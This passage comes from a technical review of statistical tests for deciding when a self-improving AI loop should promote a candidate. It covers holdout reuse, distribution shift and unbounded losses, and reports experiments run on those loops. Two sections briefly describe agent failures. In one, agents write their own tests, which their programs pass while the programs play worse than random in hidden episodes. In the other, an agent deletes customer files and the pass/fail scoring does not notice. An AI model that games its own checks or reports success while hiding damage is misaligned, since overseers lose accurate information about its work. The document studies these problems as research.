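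The last column of the table shows a repair that computes a threshold for each calibration group and uses the strictest one. It works mostly by leaving inputs unanswered, and at the 10% budget the share of inputs answered fell from 62% to 2%. The repair still has no guarantee for groups missing from the calibration data.

These failure rates don't carry over directly to promotion tests. A harder group of inputs is enough to break a limit on one classifier's error rate, but it doesn't affect a paired comparison if it lowers both systems' scores equally. Groups where the candidate's advantage is smaller or negative can make the comparison misleading.

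### Reweighting the test tasks

If developers know the mix of tasks in use, they can weight each holdout task by its group's share of tasks in use divided by that group's share of the holdout set. In the example, easy tasks get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard tasks get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted improvement is then −2.5 points, the correct value for the equal mix.

An e-process can't use these weights directly. With a stake of one half, a loss on a hard task would multiply E by 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25, and Ville's inequality applies only to nonnegative values. Dividing all the weights by 2.5 solves this. A win on a hard task then multiplies E by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, as before, while the factors for an easy task are 1.125 and 0.875. Eight straight wins on hard tasks still reach the threshold of 20, but it takes 26 on easy ones.

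Reweighting requires the correct share for each group of tasks. A developer who expected a 70/30 mix would calculate a gain of half a point, although the candidate loses 2.5 points at the actual 50/50 mix. The tasks within each group must also stay the same, and the holdout set must contain every kind of task that users bring, since no weight can make up for a missing group.

### A separate requirement for each group

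A developer who doesn't know the future mix of tasks can require a gain in every group. A candidate that is better on both easy and hard tasks is better on any mix of the two. Each group's test can use the full 5% error level, because a candidate that is no better in some group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But good candidates fail more often, because they have to show a clear gain in every group, and each group has only its own share of the tasks.

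Hamm and Zhang's milder rule requires a gain on average and allows each category to fall below a reference score by at most a set tolerance. If the reference were the incumbent's score and the tolerance were five points, ten promotions could lower a category by 50 points. Hamm and Zhang instead use either the starting system's score or the best score so far, which keeps the losses from adding up.

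The experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small language model that both solved the problems and rewrote its own prompt. Each rule had 15 runs of 50 decisions. Under the two rules that used only the average score, 13 of 30 runs at some point adopted a prompt that scored more than 20 points below the starting prompt in some category. The average had risen in all 13, and none of the final prompts still showed the loss. No run had such a loss under the two rules that checked each category, one against the starting score and the other against the best score so far. The average gain was 44 and 40 points under the two rules without a category check, 37 with the starting score as the reference and 34 with the best score so far.

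The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. If ε is the largest error in a category's measured score, the guarantee is that no category falls more than the tolerance plus 2ε below its starting score. With 100 tasks per category and a 5% error budget split over 50 decisions, ε is about 22 points, so the guarantee allows a fall of 50 points. Reducing 2ε to five points would take about 8,100 fresh tasks per category for each decision. The guarantee does not cover categories that nobody measures.

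### Drift during a run

The tasks in use may also change gradually while the loop runs. Cai and colleagues account for this by subtracting the total variation distances between successive rounds' tasks from the total gain their rule guarantees. If the tasks don't change, ten promotions worth at least one point each guarantee a gain of 10 points. If the distribution moves by 0.3% in each of 50 rounds, the deduction is 15 points, so no gain is guaranteed. The bound compares the final system on the latest tasks with the first system on the original ones, so a lower score could just mean that the tasks have become harder, even if every promotion was right.

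Drift tests can show when old results may no longer apply. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) measures drift by the energy distance, which is large when old and new tasks differ more from each other than tasks within each batch do. On two replayed streams of tasks, agents with frozen prompts and tools fell further behind continually updated ones as this distance grew. The distance explained a little over a quarter of the variation in this gap (correlation −0.53). Sengupta instead checks whether the incumbent's scores show a trend over time and, if they do, requires stronger evidence from candidates.

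Both methods assume that a harmful shift affects the quantity they measure. The incumbent's average can stay flat while the tasks change, for example if the incumbent is equally good at the old and new tasks and only the candidate is worse at the new ones. A test that finds no drift doesn't show that the distance is below 1.5%.

### Shift caused by the promotion itself

Promoting a new version of a system can change the tasks it faces. Users who notice that an assistant has become better at long jobs will give it longer jobs, and opponents in a game adapt to a new strategy. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated games. In 51 of 90 decisions, none of the options the verifier rated highest was among the best after deployment. In one poker game, 2.5% of the updates with a measured gain made the player worse when opponents had one step to respond,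 and 51.7% did when opponents had eight steps.

Sengupta's correction reduces the estimated gain before the decision. Let L be the lower confidence limit for the gain, W the Wasserstein distance between the two systems' scores, and ε an estimate of how strongly changes to the system shift its results. The candidate passes if

L − ε · W

is no lower than a small negative tolerance. To calculate W for equally many runs of each system, sort both lists of scores and average the gaps between entries of the same rank.

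With pass/fail marks, W is the difference between the two pass rates, so a candidate with the same pass rate as the incumbent gets no deduction, even if promoting it would change the tasks completely. In the easy-and-hard example, W is two points, so ε would have to be 2.25 to turn the two-point gain into the actual loss of 2.5 points. Sengupta estimates ε from earlier changes to the system and says the correction depends on a known bound for ε.

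Cai and colleagues prove a bound that subtracts the total variation distance between the tasks the current system would attract and those its replacement would attract. They subtract it only once because the current system's score already reflects performance on its own tasks. A developer would need an upper limit on this distance before promoting the replacement, but the tasks that could be used to estimate it arrive only afterwards.

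### Fresh samples from use

Testing on a random sample of current tasks avoids the need to model the shift. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, applied this approach to electricity grids. Operators need to know whether losing any single line would overload another. Running a full calculation for every line is slow, so a fast approximation selects cases to skip. Manoharan's method runs the full calculation on a random sample of cases in each period and uses the results to decide which others are safe to skip.

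The target was an overload rate of at most 15% among the skipped cases, with 90% confidence. On a simulated grid with 1,354 nodes, the rate was 67% with a threshold based on past data and 1.1% with fresh samples. On a smaller grid, where a new controller had caused the shift, the rates were 16.6% with past data and 4.3% with fresh samples. The method achieved the lower rates by running more of the full calculations, 47% of them on the large grid and 84% on the small one.

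For an AI system, the equivalent is to run the incumbent and the candidate on a random sample of users' current tasks and apply the paired test to the results. This requires a reliable way to mark the answers, since real tasks rarely come with unit tests or an answer key. Small samples also miss small gains. If two systems differ on 10% of 500 tasks, the candidate must win at least 32 of those 50 to pass a single test at the 5% level, a lead of 2.8 percentage points over the full sample. A sample that dates from before the promotion also can't show how users will respond to the new system. Measuring that requires a trial with some users.

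## Why the guarantees need scores with a known range

The tests described so far rely on scores with fixed limits, such as pass/fail marks, which can only be 0 or 1. Mistakes in actual use can waste time or money or do damage, and none of these losses has a natural maximum.

Suppose an incumbent spends $10 on every task. A candidate spends $9, except that once in 10,000 tasks an error raises its cost to $20,010. It therefore gains $1 on nearly every task and loses $20,000 on a rare one. Its average gain per task is

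0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 20,000 ≈ −1 dollar.

A holdout set of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such error. In those samples, the candidate saves exactly $1 on every task, and there is no sign of a problem in the results. In the other 10% of samples, the average gain is about −$19 or worse, so 1,000 tasks never give an estimate close to the true value. Even with 10,000 tasks, 37% of samples contain no error.

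If particular tasks trigger the error, a reused holdout set without any of them will make the candidate look good in every round.

The usual test for an average, the t-test, divides the average gain by a standard error estimated from the sample. In the 90% of samples without a loss, this estimate is zero, so the candidate passes at any error level. A rarer and larger loss would make the test give the wrong answer more often. In *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems*, Romano (2004) notes that the t-test's worst-case error rate is 100% at every sample size for most models that make no assumption about the shape of the data.

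### Where the proofs use the range

Ville's inequality requires that the gambler's money never fall below zero. Let z be the candidate's gain on a task and λ the stake per dollar of gain. Each task multiplies E by

1 + λz.

With pass/fail marks, z is 1, 0 or −1, so any stake λ up to 1 is safe. If a candidate can lose up to B dollars on a task, λ can be at most 1/B. With B = 20,000, a gain of $1 multiplies E by at most 1.00005, so it takes about 60,000 such gains in a row for E to reach 20.

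Dividing every score by 20,000 to bring the losses within the range of pass/fail marks would shrink the gain to be detected by the same factor. A more complex betting rule doesn't help with a single score either. In *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, Ramdas (2026) proves that when scores lie between 0 and 1, any valid bet on one score returns no more than some linear bet of this form, whatever the outcome.

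No valid test can always approve a perfect record much before 60,000 tasks. A candidate that has a 1 in 20,001 chance of losing $20,000 on each task, and otherwise gains $1, has an average gain of zero. Its chance of completing n tasks without a loss stays above 5% until n reaches about 60,000, so a test that always approved a shorter perfect record would promote this candidate too often.

Inequalities for averages also depend on the range. If the gains span a range of width R, Hoeffding's inequality requires an average gain over n tasks of at least

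R · √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

For 1,000 tasks, a 5% error level and R = 20,001, that is $774 per task, although the candidate can never gain more than $1. The inequality that Sun and colleagues use for graded scores accounts for the variance and is less sensitive to the range. It still needs the range, both to limit how far one score can shift the average and to estimate the variance from the sample.

### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

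The number of tasks needed grows with the largest possible loss, and no number is enough if the developer can't put any limit on that loss. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that a test of an average cannot both control its error rate and have useful power unless something restricts the extreme values.

The theorem concerns a collection of possible distributions of the gain. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists its three conditions:

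- Every distribution in the collection has a finite average.
- Every number is the average of at least one of them.
- Any mixture of two distributions in the collection also belongs to it.

If a test promotes a candidate at most 5% of the time under every distribution in the collection with an average gain of zero or less, it also promotes every real improvement at most 5% of the time. A developer could do just as well by ignoring the data and promoting one candidate in 20 at random.

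The proof turns a good candidate into a useless one that looks the same. Take a candidate with an average gain of μ > 0. With a small probability ε, replace its result on a task by a loss of (1 − ε)μ/ε. The new average is

(1 − ε)μ − ε × (1 − ε)μ/ε = 0.

The altered candidate is useless, so the test may promote it at most 5% of the time. But the extreme loss is absent from all n tasks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the results then have the same distribution as the good candidate's. The altered candidate's chance of promotion is therefore at least (1 − ε)ⁿ times the good candidate's. This means that

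chance of promoting the good candidate ≤ 0.05/(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 1,000 tasks, an average gain of $1 and ε of one in a million, the extreme loss is $999,999 and the limit is 5.005%. A small enough ε brings the limit as close to 5% as one likes. Ramdas uses the same argument to show that, for e-processes at a fixed number of tasks, a gambler protected against every useless candidate cannot expect to make money on any real improvement.

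The developer needs an actual number for the maximum loss, not just the knowledge that one exists, because the collection of all distributions with a finite maximum and minimum meets the three conditions. Watching for longer doesn't help, because, as Chen explains, the theorem also covers procedures that decide after each observation whether to continue, provided they are certain to stop eventually. Confidence intervals have the same problem. If a method's 95% intervals are valid for every distribution in the collection, they must include any given number, such as −$1 million, at least 95% of the time.

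The statistician Lucien Le Cam found a more general condition for when a useful test exists, and *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) extends it to cases his theorem didn't cover. Roughly, mixtures of the distributions to be rejected must be at least some fixed total variation distance from mixtures of those to be accepted. Replacing a share ε of a candidate's results changes its distribution by at most ε in this distance. If losses have no limit, replacing even a tiny share of a good candidate's results with large enough losses makes it useless, so there are useless candidates arbitrarily close to every good one.

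### A limit on losses is enough

The developer doesn't need to know the largest possible gain. A rare huge gain can only make the true average higher than the sample suggests, which is harmless when the claim is that the average is positive. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) develops tests that need only a known minimum score. One test calculates how much money the best fixed stake, chosen in hindsight, would have made, and rejects the hypothesis of no gain if that amount reaches 1/α. The test is valid if the developer fixes the number of tasks beforehand, but not if they stop at the first success. For a perfect record of $1 gains, it requires the same 60,000 tasks as before.

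For costs, limiting losses means capping what the candidate can spend, because the incumbent's cost can't be negative. Zhu and Duchi mention certifying that average spending stays within a budget as a possible use of their tests. If costs are known only to be nonnegative, though, the tests can show that average spending exceeds the budget but not that it stays within it, because the sample could miss a rare, enormous bill.

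An operator can set a maximum loss by stopping tasks at a spending limit. If the limit is $50 and the incumbent always spends $10, the candidate can spend at most $40 more than the incumbent on a task. The shortest error-free record that could pass then falls from about 60,000 tasks to 122. The limit also makes the candidate cheaper than the incumbent on average, because the rare error now costs $40 more than usual instead of $20,000 more. A halted task still has to count as a failure in a separate test of success. The operator may not be able to intervene in time to limit other harm, such as a deleted database.

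### Using a limit on the variance

A developer who cannot name a maximum loss may be able to limit the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, construct a sequence of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average. This allows a developer to check after every task. Their method, based on work by the statistician Olivier Catoni, reduces the influence of extreme scores. If σ² is the limit on the variance and μ the average to be tested, a score X multiplies the running total by

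exp(φ(λ(X − μ)) − λ²σ²/2),

where φ(x) is ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and −ln(1 − x + x²/2) for negative x.

An exponential is always positive, so the total can't fall below zero, whatever the scores are. The variance limit keeps the total's expected value from growing. Since exp(φ(x)) is never more than 1 + x + x²/2, its average is at most 1 + λ²σ²/2 when the true mean is μ. The second term divides by exp(λ²σ²/2), which is at least as large.

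In Wang and Ramdas's simulations with heavy-tailed data, the chance that at least one of their intervals so far had missed the true average stayed below 5% over 800 observations. For Catoni's original interval, designed for a single look at the data, that chance rose above 5% early on.

The gain in the example has a standard deviation of $200. If the developer knows only that the standard deviation is at most $200, the one-sided version of the method needs about 240,000 tasks to establish a steady gain of $1, four times as many as with a known maximum loss. This limit also has to come from outside the sample, because the measured variance is zero in 90% of samples of 1,000 tasks.

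*Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (2022) covers distributions with infinite variance. Wang and Ramdas also cover these by assuming a limit, again known in advance, on a lower power of the distance from the mean. For the power 1.5, halving the interval's width takes about eight times as many observations, instead of four.

Another option is to assume a shape for the tail. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) assumes a roughly Pareto distribution, but only for the most extreme values. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a power of that size. The largest observed losses then provide information about larger ones, but a sample in which every task gained $1 has no losses to use.

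### Testing something other than the average

Many practical remedies replace the average gain with a quantity that is easier to test:

| Approach | What a passed test shows | True value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clip losses at $100 | The average gain would be positive if no loss counted for more than $100 | $0.99 gain |
| Median | The candidate saves money on at least half of the tasks | $1 gain |
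| Pass rate with a limit of $9.50 per task | The candidate stays within the limit more often than the incumbent | 99.99% against 0% |
| Logarithms of the costs | The typical cost, as a geometric average, is lower | Almost 10% lower |

All four favour the candidate, although it raises average spending by 10%. The tests would be right about the quantities they measure.

Clipping counts every loss above a limit as equal to the limit. In the example, the clipped average is positive for any limit below $9,999. A higher limit correctly makes the average negative, but then even a candidate with a perfect record needs about 30,000 tasks to pass. Clipping gains is safe because it can only lower the average, so if the candidate still shows an improvement with its gains clipped, the true average is also positive.

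Tests of the median do not need scores with a known range. Ramdas gives one that works for any continuous distribution with a unique median. The paired tests in earlier sections are similar, since they count how often the candidate wins. PACE would promote the example candidate after eight tasks, which is correct if the goal is to find the system that is cheaper more often.

But the median doesn't determine the total bill. This problem is common in studies of medical costs, because a few patients cost far more than the rest. *Has increased clinical experience with methotrexate reduced the direct costs*, a study of treatments for ectopic pregnancy, therefore reports average costs, although the median is the usual summary for skewed data. In the example, the median suggests a saving of $10,000 over 10,000 tasks, but the expected result is a loss of about $10,000.

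A pass rate depends heavily on the threshold. With a limit of $15 per task, the incumbent always passes and the candidate fails once in 10,000 tasks. The difference now has the right sign but is far too small for an ordinary holdout set to detect.

Taking logarithms of costs makes equal ratios count equally, so going from $10 to $100 counts as much as going from $100 to $1,000. Logarithms shrink the range without giving it a limit, and the theorem applies to average logarithms too. But they make a rough limit more practical to use. If all costs lie between one cent and $10,000, their natural logarithms span only 13.8.

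### The rule of three

A developer can also set a separate limit on how often severe failures occur. If none occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit p on their rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use this rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials.

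After 1,000 tasks without a severe failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 30 times the true rate in the example. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a severe failure. If the developer tests many candidates, the limit has to hold with higher confidence. In round 10, REUSE's error level is about one in a million, so the limit is about 14 divided by the number of tasks instead of 3 divided by that number. At that level, 1,000 tasks without a severe failure only show that the rate is below 1.4%.

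The rule limits how often failures happen but not how much they cost. With 1,000 clean tasks and a known maximum loss of $20,000, the expected loss could be as high as 0.003 × 20,000 = $60 per task. With no known maximum, the expected loss could be any amount. To bring the limit on expected loss down to the usual gain of $1, the developer needs 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 clean tasks, the same number as for the e-process.

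A count of zero failures is also only as reliable as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers checked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The equivalent question for an agent is whether anyone checked for deleted files, unwanted purchases or errors that surface weeks later.

### When a bounded score leaves out the damage

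A score can have a known range and still leave out the most important outcome. Suppose an agent fixes a bug but deletes a customer's files in the process. If the unit tests check only the bug, the task counts as a pass. Every score is 0 or 1, so the proofs apply. A valid statistical test can then show that the candidate has a higher pass rate, but it provides no evidence about the deleted files.

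Measuring dollar costs captures the loss only if it occurs in the sample. Limiting the size of the loss or testing more tasks can help. If a pass/fail mark ignores the files, a sample could contain hundreds of deletions and the score would not change. The developer has to record the damage separately, for instance by checking after each task which files the agent changed.

The developer can then require a candidate to pass two tests, one for a higher pass rate and one for a low enough deletion rate. Each test can use the full 5% error level, for the same reason as when every group of tasks has its own test. Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers a single performance score, and they leave control of secondary measures such as safety and cost to future work.

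## Experiments in which hidden data check the decisions

Several groups have tested promotion rules in working self-improvement loops. Besides the reused holdout set, they keep a separate audit set that neither the agent nor the rule ever uses. After the run, they use the audit set to compare each promoted candidate with the incumbent it replaced, and they count the promotion as false if the candidate did no better. They can also calculate the optimism gap, which is the gain on the reused set minus the gain on the audit set.

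Five experiments from 2026 had these set-ups:

| Experiment | What the loop changes | Reused set | Hidden set | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | The prompt of a small language model | 40 tasks | 120 tasks | 3 to 5 per setting |
| TRUST | An agent's prompts, memory and workflow | 200 tasks | 300 tasks | 5 per setting, 30 rounds each |
| REUSE | The settings of a classifier | 2,000 or 10,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 30 per size, 200 rounds each |
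| BranchCert | The prompt of a language model | 3,000 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 6, with 8 rounds each |
| Bertran and colleagues | Training code for machine learning models | Mostly 5,000 to 50,000 examples | The same number | 3 per dataset |

A small audit set often leads to mislabeled promotions. Suppose two systems differ on 10% of tasks and the candidate is truly one point better. With 120 audit tasks, the standard error of the measured gain is about 2.9 points, and the promotion would be labeled false about 42% of the time. A candidate that is truly one point worse would look better about 31% of the time. With 50,000 audit examples, the standard error is 0.14 points, and both mistakes almost disappear.

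### How often a higher score was a false gain

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The models solved school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K, and another language model suggested one edit to their prompt each round. In one version of the experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it produced one large, real gain. A greedy rule, which kept any candidate with a higher score, found this gain but made about three promotions per run. The audit labelled 42% of these promotions false for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 3-billion one. PACE and a paired test with a fixed number of tasks both promoted only the real improvement, once per run.

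Another version had no planted gain, and the models' outputs were partly random, which made the scores noisier. The greedy rule made 13 to 21 promotions per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. Over three runs, PACE made one promotion with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest. The reported averages imply that both promotions were false. Results were similar on a second arithmetic benchmark and on multiple-choice science questions, where 67% to 93% of the greedy rule's promotions were false and PACE made none.

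The planted gains were 57 and 74 points, so they are weak evidence about ordinary improvements. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses to promote a candidate, which is 20 points on a set of 40 tasks. A five-point improvement would produce a lead of about two tasks, so PACE would nearly always reject it. With a milder harmful instruction, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points, the greedy rule gained 18 points on average and PACE gained 14, but 17% of the greedy rule's promotions were false.

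False promotions were also common with larger holdout sets. Gao and colleagues let agents edit their own prompts, memory and workflow for two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. They ran each benchmark with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Across these six settings, an average of 45.59% of the greedy rule's promotions brought no improvement on the hidden tasks, and the share ranged from 35% to 65%.

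Sun and colleagues applied the loop to a conventional classifier that uses map data from the Covertype dataset to predict whether a patch of forest has a particular kind of tree cover. In each round, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's settings. They compared five rules that keep the candidate with the largest positive gain, four of them modelled on existing self-improving systems. With 2,000 holdout examples, between 18% and 20.7% of these rules' promotions were false.

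Enlarging the holdout set from 2,000 to 10,000 examples barely reduced false promotions under the simplest of the five rules, from 75 to 71. More data makes estimation errors smaller, but a rule without a margin still accepts any positive difference. Many of the remaining differences are close to zero once the loop has found the large improvements.

### What the false promotions cost

False promotions did less damage to the final system than their number suggests:

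| Experiment | False promotions, greedy rule | False promotions, statistical test | Final gain, greedy rule | Final gain, statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, 1.5 billion parameters, planted gain | 42% | 0% | 57 points | 57 points |
| PACE, 3 billion parameters, planted gain | 30% | 0% | 54 points | 74 points |
| TRUST, average of six settings | 45.59% | 2.78% | 23.6 points | 24.8 points |
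| REUSE, 2,000 examples | 19% | 0% | 7.04 points | 7.02 points |
| REUSE, 10,000 examples | 17% | 0% | 7.19 points | 7.19 points |

With 2,000 examples, the greedy rule's worst promotion in the Covertype loop lost 0.89 points. Later improvements made up for such losses, and the rule ended level with REUSE. It also beat TRUST in two of Gao and colleagues' six settings.

The greedy rule's results were less stable, however. In the PACE experiment with the largest model, the greedy rule's final gain had a standard deviation of 30 points over five runs, compared with 4 for PACE. Gao and colleagues measured each run's largest fall from an earlier peak, which averaged 5.0 points under the greedy rule and 0.05 under TRUST. Anyone who uses the system while the loop is still running may get a version produced during such a fall.

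The greedy rule did the most damage when no improvement had been planted, lowering the smallest PACE model's accuracy by 4.9 points on average. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.0, and the largest model lost nothing, although all its promotions were false. Three runs per model are too few to show how the loss depends on model size, but they give no reason to assume that larger models would lose as much.

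### Which safeguard made the difference

REUSE made no false promotions in 30 runs at either size, but neither did a Bonferroni correction, which splits the error budget evenly and doesn't correct for reuse. The result therefore doesn't show that REUSE's correction for reuse prevented false promotions. With 10,000 examples, the Bonferroni correction had a final gain of 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19. With 2,000, it gained only 2.35, partly because its candidates had not gone through REUSE's screening on development data.

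The feedback also differed, since REUSE's proposer received only promotion decisions from the holdout set, while the other proposers received exact scores. Screening on 20,000 development examples let few candidates through. In ten further runs with 2,000 holdout examples, REUSE tested an average of 4.3 candidates per run on the holdout set and promoted 2.9 of them. Most of the search therefore relied on the development data, and the loop hardly reused the holdout set.

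Sun and colleagues also ran a variant of REUSE that tested the most promising candidate in every round. With 2,000 examples, this variant made 30 promotions in 30 runs, fewer than the 38 under the even split. This suggests that REUSE's advantage comes from screening rather than from a better division of the error budget. To isolate the effect of the reuse correction, an experiment would have to change only the error budget and keep the proposer, the screening and the feedback the same.

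The errors that the correction guards against were rare in this loop. Sun and colleagues included a PACE-style rule that tested each candidate at the 5% level on the whole holdout set, with no correction for repeated tests or reuse. Its proposer saw exact scores. With up to 1,600 candidates per run, a 5% error rate could allow up to 2,400 false promotions in 30 runs. The rule made four with 2,000 examples and three with 10,000. This is probably because most candidates were clearly worse than the incumbent and so had much less than a 5% chance of passing.

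The optimism gaps were also small. With 2,000 examples, they were 0.43 points for the greedy rule, 0.31 for the PACE-style rule and 0.05 for REUSE, with standard errors of 0.10 to 0.12. The greedy rule's measured gain was therefore about 6% too high.

Thirty runs are also too few to confirm REUSE's guarantee by experiment. Even if none of the 30 contains a false promotion, the true share of runs that do could be as high as 9.5%, while the guarantee allows 5%. Another 110 runs, with 11 different ways of dividing the error budget, provide stronger evidence because none of their 317 promotions was false.

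One comparison isolated the value of testing on the holdout set. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and loosened the criterion for submitting a candidate, so that more poor candidates reached the holdout test. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no improvement, and all 47 of its promotions were real improvements. A version that promoted every submitted candidate without a test made six false promotions, in five of its ten runs. The final gains of the two versions did not differ significantly.

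Gao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a correction for reuse. In one setting, they varied β, the allowance for how much better a bad candidate looks because tasks are reused. The share of bad promotions was 23% without the allowance, 10% with their usual value of 0.01, and zero at 0.03. But they ran each value only five times, and the 10% comes from a single run in which half the promotions were bad. A larger β also makes the test stricter overall, so a lower error level might have had the same effect.

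PACE, which has no such allowance, had a slightly lower rate of bad promotions than TRUST, averaging 1.1% over the six settings compared with 2.78%. The bad promotions occurred in only one of 30 runs for PACE and two of 30 for TRUST, so the difference means little. Both percentages count every promotion without a gain as bad, whereas TRUST's guarantee covers only losses of at least ten points.

TRUST had a higher final gain than PACE, 24.8 points compared with 22.4. It accepted about 14% of the candidates that were better on the hidden tasks, while PACE accepted 8% and the greedy rule 51%. Although TRUST rejected most real improvements, it gained slightly more than the greedy rule, presumably because a few large improvements make up most of the total.

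### Cheaper decisions and their results on fresh tasks

Wang and colleagues tested BranchCert on loops in which the model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own prompt. Each round had eight candidate prompts. A candidate qualified if it gained at least two percentage points on 1,500 mathematics problems and lost at most two on 1,500 general-knowledge questions. Fully evaluating the candidates and the current prompt takes 27,000 runs per round.

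BranchCert was replayed in eight random orders on the complete score table from each of 48 recorded rounds. It always reached the verdict that the complete table supports, after reading 19.4% of the scores on average. In 41 of the 48 rounds, the correct verdict was that no candidate qualified. On public score tables for 95 language models, a version that doesn't use scores from earlier rounds gave the wrong verdict in 2 of 384 replays, well below the 5% error rate it allows.

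The savings are smaller when the tasks have to run. A graphics processor handles many tasks at once, so it finishes some runs that can no longer affect the verdict. In a test on live hardware, BranchCert generated 48% to 62% of the text that a full evaluation needs.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues tried a rule adapted from the prompt optimiser GEPA. It accepts the first candidate prompt that beats the current one on three mathematics problems without doing worse on a few control questions. In 57.8% of replays, it accepted a candidate that did not qualify. With ten problems instead of three, the share rose to 78.6%. The two prompts often tie on three problems, and a tie counts as a rejection. A slightly larger sample therefore gives an unqualified candidate more chances to take a narrow lead.

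They also ran several rules in separate loops, three times each, with the same computing budget. BranchCert completed 12 rounds and full evaluation completed four. The final prompts solved 92.4% of the mathematics test problems under BranchCert and 86.5% under full evaluation, a difference only just over twice its standard error. The three-problem rule accepted 22 candidates, 18 of which did not qualify, and ended 0.8 points below where it started.

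BranchCert's guarantee doesn't extend to new tasks, so Wang and colleagues tested the first and last prompts of the six recorded loops on 500 fresh mathematics problems and 500 fresh general-knowledge questions per loop. Accuracy in mathematics rose by 4.9 points on average, with a standard error of 1.9. One loop gained 13.8 points, and the other five averaged about three. All five loops that had accepted a change improved. This is good evidence that the accepted changes were worthwhile overall, although the comparison doesn't test each change separately. Requiring a two-point gain on 1,500 problems probably helped, because it excludes most gains due to chance alone.

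### Agents that write their own tests

The agents in these loops could not change the holdout set. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write both the system and its tests. Language models wrote programs to play Atari video games and could edit both the program and its tests in each of ten rounds. The audit score was the program's average result over 30 hidden episodes.

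Seven models each produced one final program for each of five games, 35 in total. All 35 scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but in the hidden episodes 15 played worse than a program that presses buttons at random. Six of the seven Pong programs got the lowest possible score. Distribution shift explains part of this, because the games responded differently in the hidden episodes, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action. The experiment doesn't show how much was due to this shift and how much to easy tests.

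Guo and colleagues' remedy, called SEAL, compares each candidate with the incumbent on other hidden episodes and rejects the candidate if it is clearly worse. The agent learns only the decision. In the game Breakout, SEAL raised the average audit score for all six models tested, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. Also showing the agents the scores from the hidden comparison lowered the final result for five models and made no difference for the sixth. Each average comes from only three runs, and some of them varied widely, but if showing the scores had no effect, all five differences would be decreases only one time in 32.

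Much of SEAL's benefit came from keeping the old version when a proposal was rejected. With four models and equal numbers of proposals, the average final score in Breakout was 7.7 without any gate and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that relied on the agents' own tests, but also kept the old version after a rejection, reached 13.9. The simpler gate therefore added 6.2 points, and the hidden episodes added only 1.5 more.

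In one run, SEAL also mistakenly accepted a candidate whose score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 in the hidden comparison but fell from 17.6 to 13.8 in the audit. It then rejected the next 19 candidates because they scored only 5.7 to 8.0 in the comparison, so the loop stayed at the lower audit score. SEAL uses a fixed tolerance instead of a statistical test, so nothing limits how often such mistakes happen.

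### Gains that come from trying again

Researchers can also overestimate an improvement by measuring it on the same tasks they used to find it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind BranchCert, studied this problem in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They examined loops that rewrite an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computer tasks with unit tests, and three models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

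When the loop could search on all 89 tasks, the average success rate on those tasks rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. A second experiment split the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final check. On the 34 hidden tasks, the average was 63.2% before and after the search. One model gained 1.2 points, another lost 1.4, and the third stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the loop overfits severely, but their evidence is weak. If two harnesses differ on 10% of 34 tasks, a single comparison has a standard error of 5.4 points. Averaging over two runs and three models removes some of the noise, but the difference between a 2.1-point gain and no gain could still be due to chance.

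Their comparison with simple retries is more convincing. They gave the agent five attempts at each task with its original harness and used the unit tests to pick a successful one, which solved 82.0% of tasks. The loop, which changed the harness over five rounds, solved 79.0% of tasks in at least one round. Retrying with an unchanged harness thus did at least as well as changing it. When the model had to choose among its own five answers without unit tests, it solved 72.3% of tasks, while the loop's final harness solved 67.4%, slightly below the starting point of 68.2%.

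The same team found large gains on long games when the agent revised its harness for the game it was playing. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise the whole harness and 43.3 with a fixed one. The agent had the same number of actions in both cases, so extra attempts don't explain the difference. But the agent revised the harness on the same game it was scored on, so the result doesn't show that the new harness would help with other games.

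### One bit of feedback and 32 tokens of strategy

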